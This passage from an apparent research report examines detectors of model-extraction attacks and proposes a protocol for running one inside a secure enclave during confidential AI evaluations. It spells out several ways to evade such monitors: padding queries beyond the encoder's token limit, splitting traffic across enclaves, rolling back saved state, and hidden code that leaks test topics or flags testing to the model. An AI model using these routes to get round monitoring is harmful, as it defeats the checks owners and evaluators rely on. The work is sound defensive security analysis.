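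These detectors work only if an attacker's queries resemble the training data less than honest queries do, an assumption that Mei and colleagues state explicitly and call essential. It is reasonable for a classifier whose customers have pictures of the kind it was built for. In an evaluation, the reverse could easily be true, because an honest evaluator tries to write questions unlike anything in the training data, while a distiller can use common textbook exercises.

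### A meter for what each answer reveals

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that estimates how much information each answer reveals about the model and requires more computation from the user for answers that reveal more. The system does not flag suspected extraction.

The estimate comes from differential privacy, a field that measures how much a published result reveals about the data behind it. The owner trains a group of extra models, the "teachers", on the private training data. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 for the digit classifier. For every query the teachers vote on the answer, and the query's privacy cost depends on how far they disagree. If $n_i$ teachers vote for class $i$, and $i^*$ is the class with the most votes, the calculation starts from

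$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma}\right).$$

This formula estimates the probability that random noise of size $\sigma$, added to the votes, would change the winner. ($\operatorname{erfc}$ is a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its argument grows from 0.) With 250 teachers and $\sigma = 10$, the value used for digits, a vote of 240 to 10 gives a probability of practically zero, so the query adds almost no privacy loss. A vote of 130 to 120 gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{erfc}(0.5)$, or about 0.24, and adds much more.

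The system adds up the scores of each user's queries and compares the total with that expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. The user has to solve a puzzle before seeing the next answers, and the puzzle gets harder as the gap widens. To solve it, the user must find a string whose hash begins with $k$ zero bits, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. The server can check the solution with a single hash.

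Attackers' costs rose up to seven times as fast as honest users'. On the digit classifier, the puzzles increased the time for 10,000 honest queries from 74 seconds to 84. The same number of queries using unrelated photographs took 21,283 seconds, or nearly six hours.

But an attacker who had real pictures of digits sent 8,000 queries, waited 67 seconds, no longer than an honest user would, and ended up with a copy that was right 99.5 percent of the time. The meter adds delay for unusual queries, and some of the best extraction queries aren't unusual. In an evaluation, it might even delay the evaluator rather than an attacker, because good test questions are often near the limit of what a model can do, where the teachers would probably disagree most.

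### The 2026 detector for text

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a detector designed for language models. It uses only the text of the queries and compares each window with a reference set of past honest queries.

The detector first turns each query into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, using a small public language model, bge-small-en-v1.5. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. The detector then scales each embedding to length 1.

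To compare two embeddings $x$ and $y$, the detector uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The result is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. Liu and colleagues base $\sigma$ on the median distance between honest embeddings. They average four kernels, with half, one, two and four times that bandwidth, so that the result doesn't depend too much on one choice of bandwidth.

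Now let $X$ be a batch of $m$ embeddings from the reference set, $x_1,\dots,x_m$, and let $Y$ be the $n$ embeddings in the incoming window, $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The unbiased estimate of the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}_u^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity between two different queries in the reference batch, and the second is the same average for the window. These two averages leave out each query's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would push the estimate up. The third term subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and a window query. If both batches come from the same source, a query should be about as similar to those in the other batch as to those in its own, so the terms roughly cancel. Because self-similarity is left out,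 the estimate is right on average but can fall below zero by chance.

Three points in the plane are enough to see how this behaves. Suppose the reference batch consists of $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and use a single kernel with $\sigma=1$. The squared distances between the reference points are 4, 4 and 8, so their similarities are 0.135, 0.135 and 0.018, with an average of 0.096. Here are three possible windows:

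| Window | Average similarity within the window | Average similarity to the reference batch | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed questions: $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(2,1)$ | 0.290 | 0.373 | −0.36 |
| Another subject: $(4,4)$, $(5,4)$, $(4,5)$ | 0.527 | 0.000 | 0.62 |
| Near-copies of one question: $(1,1)$ three times | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.36 |

For the first window, the sum is $0.096+0.290-2\times0.373=-0.36$. Chance has a large effect with so few points, whereas honest windows of 1,500 queries score very close to zero. The second window scores high because it lies far from the reference points. The third lies in the middle of them but still scores high because its members resemble each other much more than the reference points do. A set of questions written in one template could therefore trigger an alarm even if their subject is ordinary.

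One comparison would depend heavily on which honest queries happened to be in the reference batch. The detector therefore draws $L=20$ batches $R_1,\dots,R_L$ from the reference set, each as large as the window $T$, and averages the results:

$$s(T)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{MMD}_u^2(R_\ell,T).$$

The defender sets the threshold using only honest queries, so they don't need examples of attacks, but the reference set must not contain any attack queries. Before deploying the detector, the defender draws 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference set and computes the squared MMD for each pair. The threshold $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of these values, and the detector flags a window if $s(T)>\tau$.

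### Results on unmixed traffic

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen pairs of attacker and honest queries. The attacker queries came from four published extraction methods:

- One method generates medical questions, and the honest queries were medical questions from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
- Another takes questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and wraps them in a template. The honest queries were the same dataset's original questions.
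- A third selects passages from Wikipedia. Its four pairs used honest texts from datasets of hate speech, news and film reviews.
- The last sends Wikipedia text or random words. Its eight pairs used honest texts from four standard language benchmarks.

For each pair, they put 80 percent of the honest queries in the reference set and kept the other 20 percent for testing. They then drew 50 honest windows and 50 attacker windows of 1,500 queries each, and repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds.

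They ran six other detectors on the same windows, after adapting them to text embeddings and setting their thresholds from honest queries. Several older detectors did badly on text without this adaptation. The table gives the results for unmixed traffic, where the queries in a window are either all honest or all from the attacker. Detection gets harder when the attacker hides a few extraction queries among honest ones.

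| Detector | What it measures in a window | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference from honest batches | 0.3% | 100.0% |
| PRADA | Distances between nearest queries | 7.3% | 77.8% |
| DATE | How odd the wording looks to a model trained on honest queries | 12.5% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | Share of unusually similar pairs of queries | 13.6% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Average distance from the centre of the honest queries | 14.2% | 100.0% |
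| Pseudo-class energy | Distance from clusters of honest queries | 14.3% | 78.6% |
| CAP | How much of the embedding space the queries cover | 16.8% | 95.4% |

The perfect detection rate is less impressive because most pairs compared quite different collections, and with 1,500 samples it isn't hard to tell Wikipedia passages from film reviews. Two of the other detectors also had perfect rates. In the SQuAD pair, both sides had the same subject matter, so the detector may have relied mostly on the template.

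MMD's clearest advantage is its low false-alarm rate. A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5 percent of honest windows, but MMD flags fewer, probably because of averaging. The threshold comes from single comparisons between two batches, while a window's score is the average of twenty comparisons and so varies less. By a rough calculation, averaging would cut the standard deviation nearly in half if the batches were independent. When Liu and colleagues used only one reference batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3 percent. With five batches, it had already fallen to 0.3 percent.

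Some of MMD's lead over the other detectors therefore comes from a threshold that is stricter than it looks. The other detectors' scores are not averaged over reference batches in this way, so it may be fairer to compare their 7 to 17 percent with MMD's 5.3 percent. MMD would still come first, but by much less. The averaging is still an improvement, though, because it hardly affected the detection rate.

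There is also less evidence for the 0.3 percent figure than the number of windows suggests. It corresponds to about six false alarms in 2,100 honest windows, but the windows in each run all came from the same held-out queries and probably overlapped a good deal. Results can then vary greatly between runs, as they did for Mahalanobis distance on the medical pair. Its false-alarm rate averaged 33.3 percent with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what you would get if it flagged every honest window in one run and none in the other two.

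The choice of encoder made little difference. With five encoders, the false-alarm rate stayed between 0.3 and 1.7 percent. The detector is also fast, taking about 1.3 seconds per window, including embedding.

### What an enclave would have to hold

An enclave can give a detector access to the queries, the answers and even the model's internal workings. But both sides have to approve whatever the detector reads, and each detector design needs different data.

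| Detector | Reads | Keeps for each user | Needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Queries and predicted classes | Many of the past queries (about 2 MB for 6,000 digit pictures, 30 MB for traffic signs) | A threshold |
| VarDetect | Queries | The last 100 queries | An autoencoder trained on the private training data, and that data's latent vectors |
| Privacy-cost meter | Queries and teachers' votes | One number | 50 to 250 teacher models, and typical costs for honest users |
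| Account-aware discrepancy | The model's internal features and predictions | The latest features (64 KB for 64 queries) | Means and covariances of the training data's features |
| FDINET | The model's internal features | Feature distances for the queries it is judging | Typical training examples, and a trained classifier |
| MMD | Query text | One window of embeddings (about 2.3 MB for 1,500 queries) | An encoder, a reference set of honest queries and a threshold |

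Most of the detectors need little memory. Even the twenty reference batches that MMD uses would take up only about 46 MB, far less than a large language model. The exception is the privacy-cost meter, which requires training many versions of a model. Training 250 versions of a digit classifier is easy, but no owner would train 50 versions of a frontier language model to monitor one evaluation.

Designs that read internal features have to connect to the code that runs the model. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI couldn't inspect some of that code, so it would have had trouble checking what such a detector did with AVERI's prompts. VarDetect avoids this problem, but its autoencoder and latent vectors come from the owner's private training data. The owner could load them into the enclave without showing them to the evaluator, who would then have to accept a detector without knowing what it treats as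 normal.

PRADA works without the model's internals or training data, but it needs predicted classes, which a language model doesn't produce. Liu and colleagues' text version doesn't need predicted classes, but it was one of the two weakest detectors at catching attackers.

That makes the MMD detector the easiest to fit into an enclave. It can run as a separate program that sees only the query text, and both sides can examine its public encoder. The reference set remains a problem. In the experiments, it always came from the same dataset as the honest windows, but an owner checking a secret test has no such set, because only the secret questions themselves are sure to resemble what the evaluator will ask.

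## Deciding what normal queries look like in an evaluation

A model owner can most easily build a reference set from its ordinary customers' queries. But benchmark queries can resemble distillation queries, so a detector built on that set would probably flag many honest evaluations.

### Why honest tests set off alarms

The most direct evidence comes from *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), which studies copying spread over many accounts. Khilar took about a million real messages from WildChat and built a detector that compares each week's traffic with that of earlier weeks. Khilar then added fifty accounts that sent machine-written maths questions, as a distiller might. The detector caught them in 79 to 93 percent of weeks, depending on the run, but honest accounts running the GSM8K maths test also set it off in 79 to 80 percent of weeks.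 On later months of data, held back until the design was final, the honest tests triggered it in 87 to 88 percent of weeks and distillation in 86 percent.

The narrow subject of the maths questions seems to have triggered the detector. Honest runs of MMLU, which covers many subjects, triggered it in only 2 to 7 percent of weeks. Khilar had designed the detector to recognise machine-generated data, but it flagged maths questions written by people even more often. It was detecting a group of accounts that concentrated on a subject ordinary users rarely ask about. An evaluator testing knowledge of pathogens would also concentrate on such a subject.

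Question templates cause a similar problem. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the MMD detector on two attacks. The detector flagged every batch from an attack that generates questions from templates and follows up on the answers. It flagged none from an attack that takes prompts from a fixed pool, a fifth of which came from public datasets such as GSM8K and MMLU. An evaluator who writes every question in one template therefore looks more like the first attacker than the second, even though the second used some benchmark questions. The batches held only 50 queries, so the detector might catch more with larger batches.

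Repeating questions can also set off an alarm. If a window of 1,500 queries contains 150 questions asked ten times each, every query has nine exact copies among the other 1,499, so about 0.6 percent of the pairs in the window are perfect matches. Honest windows of this size score so close to zero that these copies alone would probably push the score over the threshold. The detector could avoid this by counting each distinct question once and capping repeats separately.

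Finally, evaluators look for weak points, so they send difficult or forbidden requests that few customers would. Anthropic's hallmarks of distillation include volume, repetition, and content that closely matches what is most valuable for training. A good set of hacking problems fits the last of these. Exempting anyone who claims to be doing research would be risky, since Anthropic names security research programmes and educational accounts among the routes that fraudsters exploit most.

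### Older definitions of normal

The older detectors had built-in assumptions about normal behaviour, which mostly failed on text. When Liu and colleagues ran PRADA as originally designed, it flagged 51.6 percent of honest users' streams and 49.0 percent of attackers', so its alarms did not help identify attackers. SEAT was hardly better, flagging 14.3 and 15.0 percent respectively. DATE, which scores single queries, ranked a random extraction query as more suspicious than a random honest one 49.5 percent of the time, which is about chance.

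PRADA assumes that the distances between honest queries follow a bell curve. That was a reasonable guess for images, but it apparently doesn't hold for text embeddings. The adapted version, which sets its limits using honest text, did much better. It changed other things too, but much of the improvement presumably came from measuring what honest queries look like instead of assuming it.

Even a good reference set helps only if extraction queries differ from honest ones. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) criticises most existing defences for assuming that an attacker's queries come from outside the model's training distribution. It calls this assumption "increasingly unreliable" because large models now train on vast amounts of varied public data and attackers may have equally broad collections. The MMD detector compares queries with honest traffic instead of training data, so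 it makes the weaker assumption that extraction queries differ from honest ones. The attack that took prompts from a pool violated this assumption too.

Cheng and colleagues propose abandoning detection and replacing the deployed model with a group of models trained to be useful but hard to copy. This wouldn't suit an evaluation, because the evaluator would be testing the replacements instead of the original model.

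### What a few bad queries do to the reference set

Liu and colleagues tested how well the MMD detector works when its reference set contains attack queries, recalculating the threshold after adding them. The table gives averages over their fourteen pairs of attacker and honest queries.

| Attack queries in the reference set | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, 5% attack queries in the window | Detection rate, 10% attack queries in the window |
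|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The detector still caught every window made up entirely of attack queries. The other results look erratic but follow from how MMD treats mixtures. Let $P$ be the distribution of honest queries and $A$ that of attack queries. If attack queries make up a share $c$ of the reference set and a share $\rho$ of the window, then, apart from sampling noise,

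$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(\text{reference},\text{window})=(\rho-c)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,A).$$

This holds because MMD is the distance between two averages, and the average of a mixture lies on the straight line between the averages of its parts. Only the gap between $\rho$ and $c$ matters. In the four table entries with a gap of five percentage points, the detector flagged 57 to 63 percent of windows, whether the extra attack queries were in the window or in the reference set. It flagged 90 to 94 percent with a gap of ten points, and about 1 percent or less with no gap.

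The detector therefore checks whether a window has the same mixture of queries as the reference set, so it can flag a window that contains only familiar kinds of queries. Suppose the parties build a reference set that is half customer chat and half old test questions. An honest test contains no chat, so its mixture differs from the reference by 50 percentage points. If test questions differ from chat about as much as the attack queries differed from honest ones, the detector would almost certainly flag the honest test.

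### Who could supply the reference set

Model owners have the most data on ordinary queries, but some of it may come from extraction attempts. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The owner could instead use queries from earlier tests that evaluators ran through its ordinary API, which would be more like the queries in a new evaluation. In either case, the evaluator may not be allowed to read the chosen queries, and so could not tell whether the owner had picked them to flag certain subjects, or even to spy on the test.

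The evaluator knows best what its own test looks like, so it could supply the test questions as the reference set, and the detector would check its queries against them. This would catch an evaluator who adds thousands of extra questions later, but not one who includes extraction queries in the reference set from the start. The table shows that this kind of cheating could work well, since a detector whose reference set contained 5 percent attack queries missed 99.7 percent of windows with the same share. The detector also had a high false-alarm rate on clean windows, but that wouldn't affect an evaluator who sends no clean windows.

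The problem remains if the owner and the evaluator each supply a set of normal queries, even though this may seem fairer. Pooling the two sets leads to the mixture effect. If the detector keeps them separate and passes any window that resembles either one, the evaluator can design its own set so that extraction queries pass. If a window has to resemble both, the owner's set can block an honest test.

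A third party could collect retired tests from several evaluators. MLCommons, which supplied the prompts for AVERI's Gemini test, might be able to do this. Neither the owner nor the current evaluator would then control the reference, but both would have to trust the collector. A store of many evaluators' old questions would also be worth stealing. Encrypting each set for the enclave would reduce that risk, but then nobody could inspect the sets for extraction queries. Because of the mixture effect, the detector would also have to compare a new test with each old one separately and use the closest match.

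If the collection grows with every evaluation, a cheat could shift it gradually. Khilar simulated a distillation campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks used for calibration. At full volume, the detector caught it only 12 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the same campaign arriving all at once. Using a reference frozen in the early weeks raised detection to 44 percent, with 5.2 percent false alarms. A collection of retired tests therefore needs a fixed core and some control over additions, but with those it seems the least bad of these options.

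### How many alarms would be correct

Because most evaluators are presumably honest, even a low false-alarm rate can produce a large share of the alarms. Let $\pi$ be the share of evaluations in which the evaluator cheats, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose evaluators cheat in 100 of 10,000 evaluations, or 1 percent. In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, MMD detected 93.7 percent of the windows in which a tenth of the queries were extraction queries. At that rate, it would flag about 94 of the 100 evaluations with cheating. The table keeps this detection rate fixed and varies the false-alarm rate.

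| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms among 9,900 honest evaluations | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | MMD, honest queries from the same dataset as the reference | 30 | 76% |
| 1% | A common target | 99 | 49% |
| 11.6% | MMD on Khilar's weekly chat traffic | 1,148 | 8% |
| 80% | Khilar's own detector on honest GSM8K runs | 7,920 | 1% |

In the last row, an alarm barely changes the probability that the evaluator is cheating, which stays at about 1 percent. The starting figure of 1 percent is a guess. For a government institute with a contract and a reputation to lose, 1 in 1,000 might be closer, and then only 24 percent of alarms would be correct even at the lowest false-alarm rate.

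The absence of an alarm is more informative. At the rates in the first row, it lowers the chance of cheating from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,600. This applies only to cheats whose queries resemble the attacks in the experiments.

The calculation also treats each evaluation as a single window, but one pass through MMLU fills nine windows of 1,500 queries. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 1 percent of windows, an honest evaluator would have about a 9 percent chance of triggering at least one.

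### Measuring false alarms on secret tests

Nobody has measured the MMD detector's false-alarm rate on real evaluators, and a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. Khilar aimed for 1 percent, but the rate in the table jumps from 0.3 to 11.6 percent when the setting changes. Topics in real traffic change from week to week, and evaluations probably differ from each other even more.

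The parties could estimate the false-alarm rate inside the enclave, using tests that evaluators have retired. An agreed program would run the detector on each old test, using the others as references, and output only the number of false alarms, so neither side would need to read the questions. The owner would want proof that the old tests were genuine and not written to make the detector lenient. The enclave could sign a hash of every question set when an evaluation takes place, and the program could later accept only signed sets. A signature would prove that a set had been used, but not that its questions were written in good faith. Public benchmarks could add to the collection, and anyone could test those without an enclave.

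Each test has to count as one observation, however many windows it fills, because windows from the same test resemble each other. Khilar had the same problem with windows from the same week. One version of the detector raised no false alarms in 960 honest windows, which would put the false-alarm rate below about 0.3 percent if the windows were independent. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and counting each week as one observation raises the upper bound to about 12 percent.

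If $n$ independent tests produce no false alarms, the 95 percent upper bound $p$ on the false-alarm rate satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Thirty retired tests without a false alarm would therefore show only that the rate is below about 10 percent, and at 10 percent, fewer than one alarm in ten might be correct. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 tests, and lowering it to 0.3 percent would take about 1,000. Public benchmarks could probably help to reach 300 tests, but they may not resemble secret tests of dangerous abilities.

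The same runs would also show how high the threshold has to be. Liu and colleagues set theirs from random batches of one dataset, which differ only by chance. Khilar found that calibrating on randomly regrouped accounts failed because it broke up the clusters that occur among honest users. Calibrating on whole past weeks worked better. For evaluations, this suggests setting the threshold from the differences between whole tests, which would be much larger than those between random batches. But a threshold high enough to let through a new kind of honest test would also let through any extraction that differs from the collected tests no more than the new test does.

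## Running an agreed detector inside the enclave

After the two sides agree on a reference set and a threshold, the evaluator still needs assurance that the detector can't pass the evaluation questions to the owner, and the owner needs assurance that the detector checks every query. No published procedure seems to give both assurances for extraction, so the one below is a proposal, though many of its parts already exist.

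### A proposed protocol

1. The two sides agree on the detector's code, embedding model, reference set, window size and threshold, and on the form of the verdict. If they left the window size open, the evaluator could choose one so large that its test never fills it. If they left the verdict open, the owner could supply a detector that outputs the questions themselves.
2. Each side compiles the whole program from the same source code and checks that it gets the same hash. If only the owner built it, the owner could add a function that sends out the questions. If only the evaluator did, it could add one that suppresses every alarm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, warns that control of the build by one party is enough to break the others' assurance.
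3. One side starts the enclave. Both then request a fresh attestation report and compare its hashes with their own. Without this check, whoever started the enclave could run different software. The report must also show that debug mode is off, because a host could otherwise watch the program at work.
4. Only now does the owner release the key to the weights and the evaluator the key to the questions. Each encrypts its key so that only the attested enclave can use it. If they released the keys earlier, the weights or questions could end up in a machine that nobody had checked.
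5. The enclave passes every query to the detector before the model answers it, and it stops answering if the detector crashes. Otherwise the evaluator could send some honest questions through the detector and the rest straight to the model.
6. The enclave holds back all answers until the detector has judged the window they belong to. Otherwise an evaluator who hosts the enclave could collect the answers and switch it off before the verdict.
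7. The enclave signs the verdict and sends it to both sides. Without a signature, the evaluator could forge a clean result, or the owner an alarm.
8. The enclave deletes the queries, answers and keys and shuts down. If copies survived, the owner might later find a way to read the questions. The owner also stops releasing the weights to outdated versions of the program, since the evaluator could otherwise return to one with a known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

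### The closest published system

As early as 2018, *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues) described how a company could let customers run its image classifier on their own computers without giving them the weights. The classifier ran in Intel's SGX, an early type of enclave, and the customer's pictures never left the computer. To discourage customers from copying the model, the enclave also ran an early version of PRADA, an extraction detector that tracked how fast its set of stored queries grew. Customers could read the enclave's code.

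This is close to what an evaluation needs, since the queries and the weights are both secret and the detector runs between them. But Hanzlik and colleagues measured only how long PRADA took, not whether it detected attacks. They did measure the accuracy of a second detector, aimed at an attack that uses specially made images to work out a classifier's design. After training on 4,500 such images and 4,500 ordinary handwritten digits, it correctly sorted 500 new images of each kind. They add that this attack was not designed to be stealthy.

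The enclave in *MLCapsule* can refuse service by itself, so it doesn't need to notify the company of an alarm. In an evaluation, the model owner would want to be notified.

A later paper, *SODA* (2023), describes a detector on the user's device that tries to recognise adversarial use from the start, whereas PRADA needs at least 100 queries. *SecureInfer* (2025) uses an enclave and a graphics processor together to run language models. It resists copying by slightly randomising the model's outputs, which reduced a copy's agreement with the original to 56.4 percent of tokens but would spoil an evaluation.

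Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that audits a language model in an enclave, but it includes no extraction detector. They list model theft through prompts as a remaining gap in the later stage, when the public uses the audited model. The audit itself releases only one aggregated result, which gives someone trying to copy the model little information.

No published system seems to run an extraction detector on an evaluator's queries to a language model. The table compares the protocol with existing systems.

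| Step | What exists | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | PySyft runs code only after both sides approve it | Agreeing on a reference set, a threshold and a verdict |
| 2–3. Build and attestation | The Gemini pilot and WhatsApp's AI service, neither with fully reproducible builds | Attesting the detector's settings along with its code |
| 4. Key release | The Gemini pilot, and the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues | Limiting how many enclaves get the weights |
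| 5. Checking every query | *MLCapsule*, for image classifiers | Doing it for a language model under evaluation |
| 6. Holding back answers | Apparently nothing | The whole step |
| 7. Signed verdict | Schnabl and colleagues' enclave signs benchmark results | Signing a verdict on extraction |
| 8. Deletion | The Gemini pilot's framework and WhatsApp's service | Deciding what the detector may remember |

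### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the enclave loaded the agreed detector, but the detector could still be flawed. For example, the encoder that Liu and colleagues use for the MMD detector reads only the first 512 tokens. An evaluator could begin each query with a long, ordinary passage and put the real request after it. The hash would still match, but the detector would never read the request. Only a careful review of the code would reveal this flaw.

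The hash also has to cover everything that affects the detector. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, calls this measurement completeness and considers gaps in it perhaps the most likely way for such systems to fail. Gloria Z lists feature flags, environment variables and startup arguments among the things developers have to measure. If the detector reads its threshold from an unmeasured file, whoever hosts the enclave can raise it until no window triggers an alarm. The host could also tamper with the reference set, window size or embedding model if these are unmeasured. One solution is to write the hashes of all these files into the measured program and have it refuse to start if any file doesn't match its hash.

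Engineers can easily miss security problems in an enclave. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's AI service before launch, eight of them severe. One was that the attestation didn't cover the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The software that manages the virtual machines could have used these tables to invent a device with access to protected memory, and the attestation would still have looked valid. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the audits also found unneeded network interfaces through which a compromised host could have taken data out. Meta fixed the serious problems, but Trail of Bits expects other enclave projects to repeat such mistakes. Running a detector inside the enclave adds code and data where they could occur.

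Measuring everything at startup doesn't guarantee what happens afterwards. As Gloria Z points out, a program can be present without ever running, and a compromised operating system can replace files after the hardware has measured them. The enclave company Tinfoil reduces the first risk with a small boot program that is included in the measurement. This program enforces a fixed configuration, checks the attached graphics processors and adds the results to the signed report. The same approach could make sure the detector starts before the model.

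The evaluator's own test code could also tamper with the detector. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes such a weakness in PySyft up to version 0.9.5, which ran submitted code inside the server process without isolation once someone had approved it. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. If a detector had run in the same process, approved test code could probably have overwritten its threshold. The Gemini pilot used a later version, 0.10, which the advisory doesn't list as affected. Schnabl and colleagues run the audit code in a sandbox so that it can't interfere with the rest of the enclave.

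### Making sure every query is checked

The detector should sit directly in front of the model, because checking the evaluator's file of questions before the test would miss any prompts the test code writes as it runs. In a test of an AI agent, most prompts contain the results of earlier steps, so they don't exist until the test is under way.

In the Gemini pilot, the model received its prompts through a connection between programs on the same machine. The operating system could give the detector sole permission to use such a connection. The model server could also count the prompts it answers and compare the total with the number the detector has read. If the two differed, the enclave would release nothing.

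Detection is more complicated in large services, which spread traffic among several copies of a model. In the design that Cohere's *Security Model* describes for its commercial service, the load balancer that routes the prompts sits outside the protected area and can't read them. If ten enclaves each received a tenth of an evaluator's queries, each detector would receive only that tenth, and some might never fill a window. The enclaves would have to send their queries to one shared detector over encrypted connections.

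An evaluator who hosts the machines could also cause this split on purpose, by starting ten copies of the approved software and sending each one too few queries to fill a window. Each copy would have the hash that the owner requires before releasing the weights. Gloria Z notes that the host of a monitored enclave can also start a second enclave without the monitoring, but in an evaluation that enclave would lack the approved hash and could not get the weights.

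The owner can prevent this by counting key releases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the server that holds the key and, for particularly risky models, keeping the server offline until someone needs it. The owner could bring it online once for each agreed evaluation. The owner also has to control that server, since anyone who can change its rules can get the weights.

### A detector the evaluator cannot read

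An evaluator who has the detector can test queries on its own copy and adjust them until they pass. The owner may therefore want to keep the detector secret, but then the evaluator's questions would be examined by code the evaluator can't read. Hanzlik and colleagues avoided this problem by letting users inspect every defence, so none relied on secrecy.

A compromise is to publish the code and hide only some of the numbers, such as the threshold, the reference set or the weights of a trained classifier. The owner can't put these in the program, because anyone with a copy could extract them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make this point about secrets in enclave programs generally. Instead, the owner would encrypt the numbers and send them after attestation, as it does with the model's weights. The evaluator could then confirm that the program outputs only one yes or no, without knowing which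 questions trigger a yes.

PySyft also lets the owner submit code with the sensitive lines blacked out. Trask and colleagues explain that even a secret program is built from small functions that are too basic to be secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and the evaluator receives proof of this check. No function on the list may send data out of the enclave or write it somewhere from which it could leave. The evaluator reads the visible code and decides whether to approve the whole program.

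This method would probably work better for a detector than it did for Gemini, because the check couldn't cover Gemini's proprietary components. The MMD detector needs only a small public language model and ordinary arithmetic, and open-source libraries provide both.

But the list restricts only which functions the hidden lines use, not what they compute with them. Suppose the owner wants to know whether the test includes questions about a particular pathogen. The hidden lines could compare each query's embedding with that of a sentence about the pathogen and raise an alarm if the two are close. This takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison. The questions would stay in the enclave, but the owner would learn something about their subject from the alarm.

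Hidden code that can change queries on their way to the model could also interfere with the test by adding a phrase that the owner has trained the model to recognise as a sign of testing. The detector should therefore get a copy of each query, while visible code passes the original to the model unchanged. Hidden code might also leak information by taking longer on some queries than others.

The evaluator can't see the detector's code, so it can't use the code to judge how often the detector raises false alarms. It could ask to try the detector on public benchmarks first and count the alarms, but it would also learn from each trial what the detector lets through. The owner might allow a fixed number of trials, or both sides could let a reviewer they trust read the full code and publish its hash. The reviewer would have to keep the detector secret from the evaluator and have no stake in the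 owner's business.

### Remembering earlier sessions

If the MMD detector loses its data at shutdown, an evaluator can evade it by repeatedly sending 1,400 queries, just short of a full window of 1,500, and then restarting the enclave. The simplest rule is to allow one session per evaluation and withhold the answers if the last window is too small to judge. That rule doesn't suit evaluators who return every month or whose tests crash halfway.

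The alternative is to save the detector's state between sessions. SGX enclaves can do this by "sealing" data, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same program on the same machine can recreate. The host stores the encrypted file and can't read or alter it. But the host can give the enclave an older copy, which is called a rollback attack.

In *MLCapsule*, the enclave counts each query and stops at the number the customer has paid for. A customer with 1,000 queries could copy the sealed file at the start, use up all 1,000 and then restore the copy to reset the counter to zero. An evaluator who hosts the enclave could likewise erase a suspicious session from a detector's record. Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX is vulnerable to such rollback and point to hardware counters, or software that spreads the record over several machines, as remedies. *Offline Model Guard*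 (2020), a design for running speech recognition on phones, prevents rollback of the stored model by making its decryption key depend on a nonce.

An evaluation has a simpler option because the enclave can't start without the owner's key. At the end of each session, the enclave would send both sides a signed hash of its saved state. At the next start, the owner would send the latest hash with the key to the weights, and the enclave would reject any state that didn't match. The evaluator would check the hash too, since an owner who hosts the enclave could otherwise restore an old state to get a second verdict on the same queries. The enclave would have to save its state before releasing any answers, or a power cut at the right moment could erase the record of those answers.

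A new version of the detector has a different hash, so it can't open the state that the old version sealed. Once both sides had approved the new version, the old one would have to pass the state to it directly.

The evaluator may object to saving anything. Schnabl and colleagues start every session in a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage, so that no trace of the prompts remains. Even one saved window of embeddings contains much of the questions' meaning. Saving only a running total of queries would be less sensitive and still be enough to enforce a cap, but the detector could no longer compare queries from different sessions.

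### Safety classifiers in private AI services

Apple, Google and Meta already run commercial services that process users' prompts in enclaves the companies can't read. Some of these services must also check for misuse, and *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists abuse monitoring among the things users still have to trust.

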